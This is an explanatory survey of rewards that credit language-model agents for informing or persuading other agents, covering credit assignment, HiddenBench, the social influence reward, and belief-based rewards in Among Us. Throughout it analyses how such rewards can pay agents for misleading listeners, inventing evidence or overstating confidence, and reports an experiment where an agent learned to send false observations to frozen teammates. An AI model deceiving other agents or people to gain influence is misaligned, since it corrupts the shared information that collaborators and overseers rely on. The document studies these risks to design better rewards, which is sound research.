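# Rewarding language models for informing and persuading other models in multi-agent training

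## Why reward an agent for its effect on other agents

In multi-agent training, several language models, or several copies of one model, learn to solve problems by discussing them. Researchers usually reward the whole group when its final answer is right. A smaller body of work, which began with game-playing agents in 2018, rewards each agent for how its messages affect the others. The reward may measure how far the messages change another agent's mind, how much they raise its chance of being right, or how many agents they win over. Such rewards give feedback on single messages, which a score for the final answer cannot do. The danger is that an agent can change minds with a plausible falsehood as well as with good evidence. Whether a reward for influence also rewards truth depends on its design, and the designs differ a good deal.

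### From one model to a discussion

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that its weights determine. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. At first the scores came from human judgements of which response was better. Zhang (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that later systems used AI judges and then automatic checks against a known answer. A model or program that scores whether an answer is correct is called a verifier.

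Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares a model's responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25, so each right response is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, then makes every token of the right responses more probable and every token of the wrong ones less so. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

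When several models discuss a question, the transcript that earns the reward has several contributors. The speaker is the agent whose message is being evaluated, and a listener, or peer, is an agent that reads the message and may change its answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. In older multi-agent research the agents mostly chose from a small set of moves or signals, whereas here, as Zhang points out, an action can be a whole message in ordinary language. The next agent reads that message, so its value depends on which agent reads it and what information that agent already has. The listeners usually change during training too. Often all the agents share one set of weights, so an update that improves the model as a speaker also changes it as a listener. Some systems avoid this by training the speaker with a frozen listener, whose weights stay fixed.

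### One reward for useful and idle messages

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent or message contributed to a shared result. The problem goes back to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls it "extremely doubtful" that a win or a loss contains enough information to solve it. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that a score for the whole run "gives every decision in a run the same number". In a discussion of four messages, for example, the first might supply the decisive fact, the second repeat the question, the third make a false claim that no other agent uses, and the fourth give the right answer. Under an outcome reward, all four earn 1. If the last agent had made an arithmetic error, all four would have earned 0, and training would have made the decisive fact less likely to appear next time.

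Even with only two agents, a shared reward gives both the same learning signal when one makes the other perform worse. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) paired a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, with a Solver, which reads it and answers. In some pairings, the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help.

The outcome reward is still right on average, because discussions that contain a useful message succeed more often, but it takes many discussions to detect the difference. If one kind of message raises a team's chance of success from 50% to 60%, a trainer would need about 200 discussions with it and 200 without before the difference in success rates reached twice its standard error, and a language model seldom writes the same message twice. The problem is worse in longer discussions. Zhang argues, without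 a formal proof, that the signal for any one decision fades into noise as a run grows. In Zhang's example, a single objection turns a run of 1,500 steps from failure to success but earns no more credit than routine chatter.

Agents may also stop contributing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined a training scheme called ReMA, in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns and one final reward applies equally to every turn. They measured each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the prediction of the next turn changed. Before training, both agents contributed substantially. After training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner, and it often returned blanks or summarised what the planner had written. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems,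 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems, so the loss of influence is better evidence than the loss of accuracy. The shared reward was not the only cause. The team traced part of the effect to a term in the training formula that divides by the number of turns and so favours short discussions. Removing the term reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A trainer can assign credit for a message in two broad ways. The first is to estimate a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the speaker had sent a different message or none, and divide the final reward accordingly. Several methods do this, some requiring more resources than others. The second is to reward the speaker directly for the message's effect on the agents that read it.

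### Teams that hold the evidence and miss the answer

One reason to reward an agent for its effect on listeners is that models often don't tell one another what they need to know. The best evidence of this comes from HiddenBench, a set of 65 decision problems. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) bases these problems on the hidden profile, a design from social psychology. Each member of a group receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some private facts, without knowing which are which. The group can find the right option only by combining the private facts.

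In one of the problems, four agents must choose where to take people in an emergency. The facts they share make West City, across a bridge, and East Town, through a tunnel, look better than North Hill, where a mudslide has blocked the walking trails and the school offers little privacy. Each agent also knows something the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. Each of these facts is easy to overlook on its own, but together they rule out both the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, which has a driveway.

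Across 15 models from four families, teams with divided evidence reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents that received all the facts reached 80.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro gained 45 percentage points from discussion and ended at 67.1%, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing. Human groups have the same weakness in a milder form. On three of the problems, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Similarly, *Consilience* (2026) reports that a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups spent substantially more of their discussion on facts everyone already had than on facts only one member held.

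Agents could combine the facts once they had all been shared, so poor reasoning is not the main cause. In a test on 18 of the problems, Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 teams and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash teams. Instructing agents to share all information worked less well, bringing GPT-4.1 teams to 46.7% on three problems. More rounds of discussion did not reliably help either, since accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell at 20. Larger groups gained less from discussion, 0.6 points with seven agents against 34.8 with three, although the decline was uneven and the results for groups of five or more rest on only five problems for each size.

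These percentages depend on how the problems were selected and how the agents discuss them. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 problems, and the researchers kept only those on which its agents scored at most 20% before discussion, which guarantees low starting scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, ran HiddenBench under their own discussion protocol and got 64% to 65% from two small untrained Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 34% from an untrained Gemma-3 model of similar size. A better protocol can raise scores substantially without any training. When Li and colleagues had agents first exchange one or two relevant facts each and name a reason to doubt the leading option, GPT-4.1 teams went from 3.7% to 80.0%. Any reward for informative messages has to be judged against simple changes like this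 one.

But teams cannot always disclose everything. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, point to limits of bandwidth, memory and context length. Coding agents that each read part of a large repository cannot paste all of it into the conversation, so they have to choose what to pass on. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, call this choice selection and separate it from two other points of failure, a message format that cannot carry the needed information and a listener that misuses what it receives. The disclosure experiment attributes most of the HiddenBench failure to selection, which is a natural target for a speaker's reward because the speaker does the selecting. Outcome rewards give little help with selection at the start of training. If a team succeeded 3.7% of the time on a problem, about three in four batches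 of eight discussions would contain no success and would give GRPO no learning signal. The outcome scores in those batches would be the same even if a message had raised a listener's belief in the right answer from 5% to 20%.

### Influence, persuasion and truth

In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is one that an agent receives for some quality of its own behaviour, such as exploring unfamiliar places, separate from any reward for the task itself. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave game-playing agents an intrinsic reward for changing what other agents did. They could compute it without a correct answer, by comparing the other agents' behaviour with and without the influence. Most of the later rewards are intrinsic in a looser sense, because they also depend on a message's effect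 on other agents but the trainer needs an answer key to compute them.

Jaques and colleagues used an influence reward, which an agent receives for changing a listener's behaviour or belief in any direction, so a correction and a deception that shift the listener equally far receive the same reward. They acknowledged that one agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way. Whether the listeners' own interests protect them is disputed.

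A persuasion reward credits the speaker for moving a listener toward the answer the speaker argues for, whether that answer is right or wrong. For example, *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trained a model to persuade other models of a given claim while considering the objections they might raise.

A truth-anchored reward gives an agent credit for moving a listener toward the answer known to be correct. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used one in a version of the game Among Us, where crew members must work out which player is a hidden imposter. They rewarded each crew member according to how its messages changed the others' suspicion of the true imposter. They chose this reward because winning or losing the game was too sparse a signal to teach good discussion.

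Persuasion and truth-anchored rewards agree when the speaker argues for the right answer but conflict when it argues for a wrong one. A persuasion reward is therefore safest when speakers are usually right or listeners are hard to fool. Its advantage is that it doesn't require an answer key, which many questions worth discussing lack. A trainer who has a key can use it during training and still deploy the agents on questions without one, hoping that the habits they learned carry over.

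### Measuring a change of mind

All of these rewards need some measure of what a listener thinks. The crudest measure is the listener's answer, and a more detailed one is its belief, the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Two listeners may both choose B, one with a slight preference and the other with near certainty, and a message can move either of them toward A without changing its answer. Trainers can read a belief from the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, estimate it by sampling many answers, or ask the model to state it. Shi and colleagues found that the probabilities models stated were often no more useful to a partner than a bare choice of action, but became useful once their biases were corrected. They aimed for calibration, which means that answers given a probability of 70% should be right about 70% of the time.

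To turn a belief into a score, several designs use surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a listener gives to the correct answer:

surprisal = −log₂ p(correct answer)

Surprisal, measured in bits, is roughly how unexpected the correct answer is to the listener. It is 0 bits when the listener assigns the correct answer a probability of 1, 1 bit at a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits at 1/8, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

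Information gain is how much a message reduces a listener's surprisal at the correct answer. Raising the probability the listener assigns to that answer from 1/8 to 1/4 is a gain of 1 bit, and so is raising it from 1/2 to 1, because each change doubles the probability. Lowering it from 1/2 to 1/8 is a gain of −2 bits. With several listeners, the gains add up. A fact that a listener already knows brings no gain, however important it is, because it doesn't change the listener's belief.

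The measure applies to messages in context, and an accurate message can still provide no information. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it saw. Exchanging these estimates gives the agents 0 bits of information about the match, while exchanging the types gives them 1 bit because they then know whether the order was correct.

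### An example discussion

An invented example lets us compare the designs on the same numbers. A question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. Two listeners each give every option a probability of 1/4. Each listener answers with the option it thinks is most likely, and while all four are tied, both answer B. A speaker then sends one of three messages, and both listeners respond in the same way.

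| Message | Speaker's own answer | Each listener's belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Belief in D | Each listener's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | B |
| 1: true evidence for A | A | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | A |
| 2: misleading case for B | B | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | B |
| 3: invented evidence for A | A | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | A |

Message 2 strengthens a belief without changing an answer, so it separates rewards based on beliefs from rewards based on the number of listeners who change their answers. Message 3 is included because an agent could make up a fact that happens to favour the correct option, a problem that Chen, Lin and colleagues raise in their work on information rewards. The listeners cannot tell message 3 from message 1, and they end up with the same beliefs after either one. Any reward that treats the two messages differently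 must therefore use information that doesn't come from the listeners, such as a record of what the speaker knew.

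## The social influence reward for game-playing agents

Later designs adapt the influence reward that Jaques and colleagues introduced in a 2018 preprint and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. They wanted agents to coordinate even though each learned from its own reward. Earlier methods relied on rewards hand-crafted for a particular game or let agents see each other's rewards. The influence reward requires neither, but any tendency toward helpful influence has to come from another part of the training.

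### How the reward measures influence

At each step of a game, an agent receives

r = αe + βc

where e is the reward from the game itself, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the trainer chooses.

To calculate c, the trainer first takes the listener's probabilities for its next action, given what the speaker actually did. The trainer then substitutes other actions the speaker might have taken, leaving the listener's view and memory unchanged, and recalculates the probabilities each time. Averaging the results, with more weight on the speaker's likelier actions, gives an estimate of how the listener would behave if it took no account of the speaker. The influence reward is the gap between the two distributions, summed over all the listeners:

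c = Σ D_KL[ p(listener's action | speaker's actual action) ‖ p(listener's action, averaged over the speaker's possible actions) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same options,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Each term compares the two probabilities of one option and weights the result by the option's probability under P. The total is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

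In the example discussion, we can treat each listener's belief as its distribution over answers. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to send message 1, the true evidence for A, or message 2, the misleading case for B. On average, a listener then gives A and B a probability of 1/3 each and C and D 1/6 each. After message 1, it gives A 1/2 and the other options 1/6 each. C and D haven't moved from their averages, so only A and B contribute:

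D_KL = 1/2 × log₂(3/2) + 1/6 × log₂(1/2) ≈ 0.2925 − 0.1667 ≈ 0.126 bits

Message 2 swaps the roles of A and B and also earns 0.126 bits. With two listeners, each message earns about 0.25 bits, so the reward is the same for both. Comparing the listener's belief with its belief under silence, instead of with the average, would raise the reward to 0.21 bits per listener, but it would still be the same for both messages.

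The expected value of this reward is the mutual information between the speaker's action and the listener's, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof is short, because mutual information can be written as

I(speaker; listener) = Σ p(speaker's action) × D_KL[ p(listener's action | speaker's action) ‖ p(listener's action) ]

and the divergence on the right is the influence reward for one action. In the example, a listener's answer carries 1.918 bits of uncertainty if we don't know which message it read and 1.792 bits if we do, and the difference is again 0.126. Jaques and colleagues caution that whether agents actually learn to maximise mutual information depends on how training unfolds. They rewarded the divergence for each action, and not one overall estimate, because it shows the speaker which of its actions had an effect.

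Mutual information also depends on how often the speaker sends each message. If it sent message 1 nine times in ten, a listener's average response would be close to its response to message 1, so message 1 would earn only 0.006 bits per listener, while message 2 would earn 0.413. The expected reward would fall to 0.047 bits, from 0.126 when the two messages are equally common. On this question, the reward therefore encourages a mostly truthful speaker to mislead more often. Across many questions that look alike to the listener, a speaker could use both messages honestly by arguing for whichever of A and B is right. But it would earn just as much by always arguing for the wrong one, as long as the listeners kept responding in the same way.

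### Three experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games in which five agents move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent cannot harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks too many ruins its own supply. Each agent sees only part of the map, and each does better in the short run by letting the others clean the river or limit their picking. The baseline agents learned from the game reward alone with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

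In the first experiment, some agents earned the influence reward and acted before the others, who could see their actions. These groups eventually collected more apples than groups in which agents had the same view of each other's actions but none earned the influence reward. In one Cleanup run, the rewarded agent stood still unless it was chasing an apple, while the others wandered. When it moved toward an apple outside a neighbour's view, it revealed that the apple was there. When it stayed still, an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees. The signal was reliable partly because the agent also earned game reward for apples, so it had its own reason to move toward them.

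Another experiment used a simple game in which one agent could free another from a box. Agents trained on the game reward alone never opened the box, whereas agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. This confirms that the influence reward encourages actions with large effects on others, but the only large effect available in this game was helpful. Locking a free agent in a box would also have changed its behaviour, so the same reward could have encouraged that too.

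The second experiment added a message channel. At each step every agent sent one symbol, which the others read at the next step. The set of possible symbols had nine members in the best Cleanup setting and seven in the best Harvest setting. The symbols had no fixed meaning, and agents could send them without penalty. Agents that pursue only their own reward rarely learn to use such a channel. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a study in which self-interested agents ignored their message channel and coordinated only through the offers they made. Jaques and colleagues gave each agent separate outputs for moving and for sending messages. They trained the movement output on the game reward alone and the message output on a mixture of the game and influence rewards.

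Groups with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples for most of training than groups with the same channel but no such reward. In the best Cleanup setting, α was zero, so the message output was trained on the influence reward alone. In the best Harvest setting, the message output was also trained on game reward.

The researchers then looked for signs that the symbols meant something. Agents with the influence reward matched their symbols to their own actions more consistently than the baseline agents did. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain why this is weak evidence of communication. They distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages relate to what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what another agent does. In simple two-player games, they found agents whose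 messages predicted their own next move but had no effect on the other player. Jaques and colleagues also measured how closely a listener's next action followed the speaker's symbol. The link was strong only when influence was at or above its average, and influence exceeded the average in fewer than 10% of steps. They concluded that listeners attended to messages selectively, when it benefited them.

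The paper's best evidence that listeners benefited is a correlation across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds. Agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more game reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup (explaining about 45% of the variation in reward) and 0.34 in Harvest (about 12%). These results are consistent with messages carrying useful information but don't prove it, because good training settings could have made agents both better at foraging and more responsive to messages.

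The first two experiments required access to the listeners' networks. In the third, each agent trained its own model to predict what the others would do next and used that model to estimate its own influence on them. It was rewarded only for influencing agents within its view, whose actions it could predict more accurately. The figures below show the total points each group earned at the end of training. They include results for inequity aversion, an earlier method that penalises agents when their rewards diverge from the group's and requires them to see those rewards.

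| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the A3C baseline in both games, but none was best in both. Influence through the message channel did worse than influence through visible actions in each game. The figures come from the best settings found in a search, with five random seeds each. Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having fewer competitors inflated the group's total.

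### When influence must carry information

An agent can influence others through its actions by getting in their way, but Jaques and colleagues argue that it can influence them through messages only by providing useful information. A listener is free to ignore a symbol, and because only the game reward trains its movements, it will learn to respond to the symbol only if doing so earns it more apples.

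The argument depends on the listener continuing to learn from its own reward and being free to ignore the speaker. It also depends on the two agents meeting repeatedly, as the researchers point out. A speaker that lies then loses influence as the listener learns to disregard it, but the researchers warn that this may not hold in a one-off exchange.

Even when both conditions hold, messages need only be useful on average. Suppose a listener must choose between two equally likely options, and the speaker recommends the right one 60% of the time. The listener does better to follow every recommendation, because it will be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The speaker earns as much influence from its wrong recommendations as from its right ones, so the reward gives it no incentive to become more accurate unless the listener starts to doubt it.

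The first condition fails with a frozen listener, which may still disregard some messages but no longer learns from training which ones to disregard. Repeated meetings help only if the listener can remember earlier exchanges and check how they turned out. In the example discussion, the speaker would keep earning 0.126 bits from each frozen listener, however many times it used the misleading case for B.

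Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when listeners stop learning. They trained a cooperative team to share observations while exploring a map or navigating to assigned goals. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own task reward, while the other members stopped learning. The new agent learned to send false information about what it had seen. Sending messages raised its score by 128% and 229% in two exploration tasks and by 112% in navigation. In the first exploration task, its teammates' average score fell from 67.1 to 45.6. When the teammates could learn again, their average recovered to 60.8. The new agent's score fell from 103.7 to 32.9, below the 45.5 it had reached without messages.

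The newcomer in this experiment sent misleading messages because it was competing for the same cells of the map, and when the researchers removed the competition, messages gave it no advantage. A pure influence reward doesn't create this incentive to deceive, but it doesn't reward honesty either. The experiment does support the idea that listener training matters, since listeners that were easy to exploit while fixed became hard to exploit once they could adapt.

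The second condition fails in a single exchange because the speaker receives its reward before the listener can detect the error. A listener that is still in training may learn to distrust similar messages in later discussions, so repeated discussions during training could partly replace repeated exchanges within one discussion. This works only if the listener's reward reflects the mistake. If the listener cannot tell speakers apart, it may also learn to distrust honest ones.

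The reward can also fail because listeners don't respond to messages at all. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) tested it on a task in which a speaker and a listener each see a different handwritten digit, and the listener must give the sum. Without communication, the listener can be right only 10% of the time. The researchers counted a run as good if the pair ended above 20%. None of the 50 runs with the influence reward was good, and no runs were good without an extra reward either. Rewarding the listener for responding to messages produced good runs 88% of the time, and rewarding the speaker for sending different messages in different situations raised this to 98%. In a longer game, in which one agent could see treasure that only the other could reach, the influence reward also brought no significant improvement.

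Eccles and colleagues suggest that the speaker never gained any influence over the listener and so had nothing to learn from. They add that, for a fixed listener, the most influential messages don't depend on what the speaker sees. The reward therefore gives the speaker no reason to send one symbol for a 3 and another for a 7. Language models avoid part of this problem because they already understand and respond to messages before multi-agent training begins. The greater concern with them is that they often accept wrong arguments.

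### Variants that count the listener's benefit

One way to reduce the dependence on a sceptical listener is to include the listener's reward in the speaker's. In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) began with a reward based on mutual information, which an agent earns by affecting where another agent goes next. They objected that this measure doesn't show whether the effect is valuable. Their alternative, the value of interaction, rewards an agent for increasing the other agent's expected reward.

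Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combined these ideas in one formula, with three weights of its own:

reward = Σ over listeners [ α × influence + β × influence × listener's reward + γ × change in listener's expected future reward ]

The α term is the original influence reward. The β term multiplies influence by the listener's reward, so a speaker shares in the good or bad results of the behaviour it caused. Suppose a listener in the example discussion earns 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The β term is then 0.126 per listener for message 1, which leads each listener to the right answer, A, and 0 for message 2, which leads each listener to B. The β term therefore distinguishes the two messages, but the trainer needs to know which answer is right.

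The γ term is less dependable because it relies on the listener's estimate of its own chance of success. After either message, a listener gives its preferred answer a probability of 1/2. If its estimate of success equals its confidence, the two messages score the same, since a listener that believes a false message also expects to do well. Training the estimate against actual results can correct this, but only if the listener keeps learning.

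Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed in *PMIC* that agents trained to maximise mutual information can also coordinate closely on a poor plan. In their test game, two agents earn 11 points for rescuing target A together, 7 for target B and 5 for target C. Two methods that maximise mutual information settled on B or C more often than PMIC did, and the agents' behaviour was at least as strongly correlated there as at A. PMIC increases mutual information in the runs that earn high rewards and reduces it in the rest, which makes agents more likely to abandon a mediocre plan.

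Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, instead rewarded an agent for helping its teammates close the gap between the value they currently expect and a target value. They tested several methods on two games with rare rewards. In the first, where two agents had to push a heavy box together, their method scored 147, the value of interaction 136, the original influence reward 87 and Wang and colleagues' mutual information reward 75, although scores varied widely between runs. In the second, where both agents had to reach a locked room, the success rates were 68% for their method, 46% for mutual information, 34% for the value of interaction and 25% for the original influence reward. Their method also included a bonus for exploring unfamiliar behaviour, so its lead is not due to the influence measure alone. Counting the listener's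 benefit seems to help, but these results don't establish a reliable ranking.

A different approach rewards the listener. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) describes transfer empowerment, a reward that encourages an agent to adapt reliably when its partner's actions change. Empowerment is the most information an agent's actions could convey to its later observations, or roughly how much the agent can affect its own future.

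*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts empowerment with the reward used by Jaques and colleagues, which rewards an agent for influencing others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". The paper's agents instead increase either their own empowerment or that of a chosen partner. In one simulation, an elastic cord joins two pendulums, each with its own motor. When both agents pursued their own empowerment, a much stronger one tended to swing upright and hold the other down. When one agent worked to increase its partner's empowerment, the partner could swing upright even with a motor too weak to do so otherwise. However, empowerment gives a partner more options without necessarily making it better informed, and these agents exchange no messages.

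A later version of the influence reward, used to train language models, specifies the direction in which other agents' behavior should change. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) applies it to Werewolf, in which a hidden minority of wolves tries to avoid detection. A speaker earns reward when the other players' later votes and accusations move toward the outcome it intended. The same reward therefore trains the majority to get wolves voted out and the wolves to hide the truth by turning suspicion onto innocent players.

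## Among Us: rewarding messages that raise belief in the true answer

The Werewolf reward depends on the speaker's intention, whichever side the speaker is on. Sarkar and colleagues instead scored every message against the truth in their version of Among Us. To do this, the trainer uses the imposter's identity, which the crewmates don't know.

### The game and its polls

Four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms on a small grid. Each player receives short text reports of who is in its room and who is entering or leaving. The crewmates win if they finish all their tasks or vote out the imposter. The imposter knows everyone's role, can kill a crewmate in the same room, and wins when only one crewmate is left. A crewmate sees nothing while it works on a task, so it can miss a murder in the same room.

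A player who finds a body can report it and start a discussion. Each living player speaks twice, in random order, with up to 20 tokens per message. Everyone then votes, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. Winning is worth 1 and losing −1. A claim about who left which room may conflict with what another player saw, whereas players in the similar party game Mafia have no way to check each other's statements.

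Before the discussion and after every message, the game program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote out. It records the probability the model gives to each possible vote as the crewmate's belief. These polls don't affect the game, but the trainer can use them to measure how each message changed the crewmates' beliefs.

### One signal for listening, another for speaking

Sarkar and colleagues used the polls first to train listeners. A loss is a quantity that training tries to reduce, and the listening loss is

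listening loss = −log p(true imposter)

This is the listener's surprisal, apart from the base of the logarithm. The loss from the first poll trains a crewmate to draw conclusions from what it saw during play, and the losses from later polls train it to interpret the messages.

No answer key lists the right things to say, so speaking needs reinforcement learning. Let B be the total belief in the true imposter, summed over the living crewmates. The speaker then earns

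speaking reward = B after the message − B before the message

In the example discussion, message 1, the true evidence for A, raises each listener's belief in A from 1/4 to 1/2, so with two listeners its reward is +0.5. Message 3, the invented evidence for A, also gets +0.5. Message 2, the misleading case for B, lowers each listener's belief in A from 1/4 to 1/6 and gets −0.17. The KL influence reward gave messages 1 and 2 the same score. Imposters receive the speaking reward with its sign reversed, so an imposter would get +0.17 for message 2 and −0.5 for message 1.

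The speaking reward favours overstating confidence. Suppose a speaker thinks A is 60% likely to be right and B 40%. If a listener adopts the same probabilities, its expected belief in the right answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the speaker makes the listener certain of A, this rises to 0.6. The listening loss works against overstatement, because the listener's average loss is lowest when it gives A 60% and B 40%. If it is certain of A, its loss is infinite whenever B is right. A listener that is still learning should come to discount speakers who exaggerate.

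### The first speaker takes the credit

The changes in belief over a discussion add up in a simple way. If the total belief starts at B₀ and stands at B₁, B₂ and so on up to Bₙ after each message, then

(B₁ − B₀) + (B₂ − B₁) + … + (Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁) = Bₙ − B₀

In the sum of the rewards, each intermediate belief is added once and subtracted once, so only the final and initial beliefs remain. Suppose one agent sends message 1 and a second agent then repeats it. If the listeners learn nothing from the repetition, the first agent earns 0.5 and the second earns 0, even if the second found the evidence independently. An agent therefore earns nothing for a message that doesn't change the listeners' beliefs, whereas under a shared outcome reward it could still be rewarded.

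The drawback is that credit depends on the order of speaking. In the HiddenBench evacuation problem, the river is just below the bridge and the dam is going to release water. Each fact looks harmless alone, but together they rule out the bridge, so whichever agent speaks second would get the credit. Because Sarkar and colleagues randomise the speaking order, this luck should even out over many games.

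The sum also stops a single speaker from profiting by misleading listeners and then correcting them. In the example, that would earn −0.17 and then +0.67, the same total of 0.5 as telling the truth at once. A reward that ignores falls in belief would not prevent such profit. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trains a single agent to ask questions and rewards increases in its own belief in the right answer, but counts any fall as zero to avoid punishing temporary doubt. Under that rule, the detour through message 2 would earn 0.67 instead of 0.5. The method also has an efficiency term, which may discourage such detours.

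### Does the guarantee for reward shaping apply?

Adding extra rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can teach an agent to pursue the extra reward at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward avoids this:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ, the potential, is any score of how promising a state is, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Here too the intermediate values cancel, so the extra reward adds the same total to every course of action and leaves the best one unchanged. With B as the potential, the speaking reward looks much like this extra reward. If the same guarantee applied, the speaking reward would help crewmates learn faster without changing which play is best.

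The guarantee also holds for several agents. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved this independently and allowed each agent a different potential.

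In Devlin and Kudenko's test game, one agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 points and a risky route, on which the pair gains 10 points if both pick the same action and loses 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents settled on the best outcome in 72% of runs. A helpful potential raised this to 100% and a misleading one reduced it to 0%, but the misled agents took the safe route, which is still an equilibrium. With a misleading bonus that lacked the required form, the agents learned to mismatch and lose 10 points. When the guarantee holds, shaping therefore cannot create a bad equilibrium, but it can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

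Beliefs meet some of the requirements for a potential. A potential may depend on the whole history, including everything said so far (*Agentic In-Context Learning*, 2026). It may also change during training (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026), so the listeners can keep learning.

The end of an episode causes a problem, however. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when an episode ends after N steps, the extra rewards add up to

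γᴺ × Φ(final state) − Φ(initial state)

Unlike the initial state, the final state depends on what the agent does. In Grześ's example, an agent prefers an ending worth 0 points to one worth 100 because their potentials are 1,000 and 10. Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this. In Among Us, that would mean taking back the reward for accumulated belief at the end of the game. Sarkar and colleagues don't do this, so a crew keeps its reward for a convincing discussion even if it later loses. They also subtract the old belief from the new one without multiplying the new one by γ, which matches the required form only when γ is 1. Neither departure seems serious here, since a crew that is confident about the true imposter is usually close to winning.

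Rewarding only the speaker matters more, because a crewmate can then gain by letting the imposter mislead the others first. In Devlin and Kudenko's proof, an agent receives the extra reward at every step, including those at which other agents act. A crewmate in Among Us receives it only for its own messages, so its rewards don't cancel. Suppose a crewmate holds the true evidence for A. If it speaks first, it raises the total belief from 0.5 to 1 and receives 0.5. If the imposter speaks first and sends message 2, the total falls to 0.33, and the crewmate then receives 0.67 for raising it to 1. If the crewmate were rewarded at every step, it would lose 0.17 when the imposter spoke, so its total reward would be 0.5 in either order.

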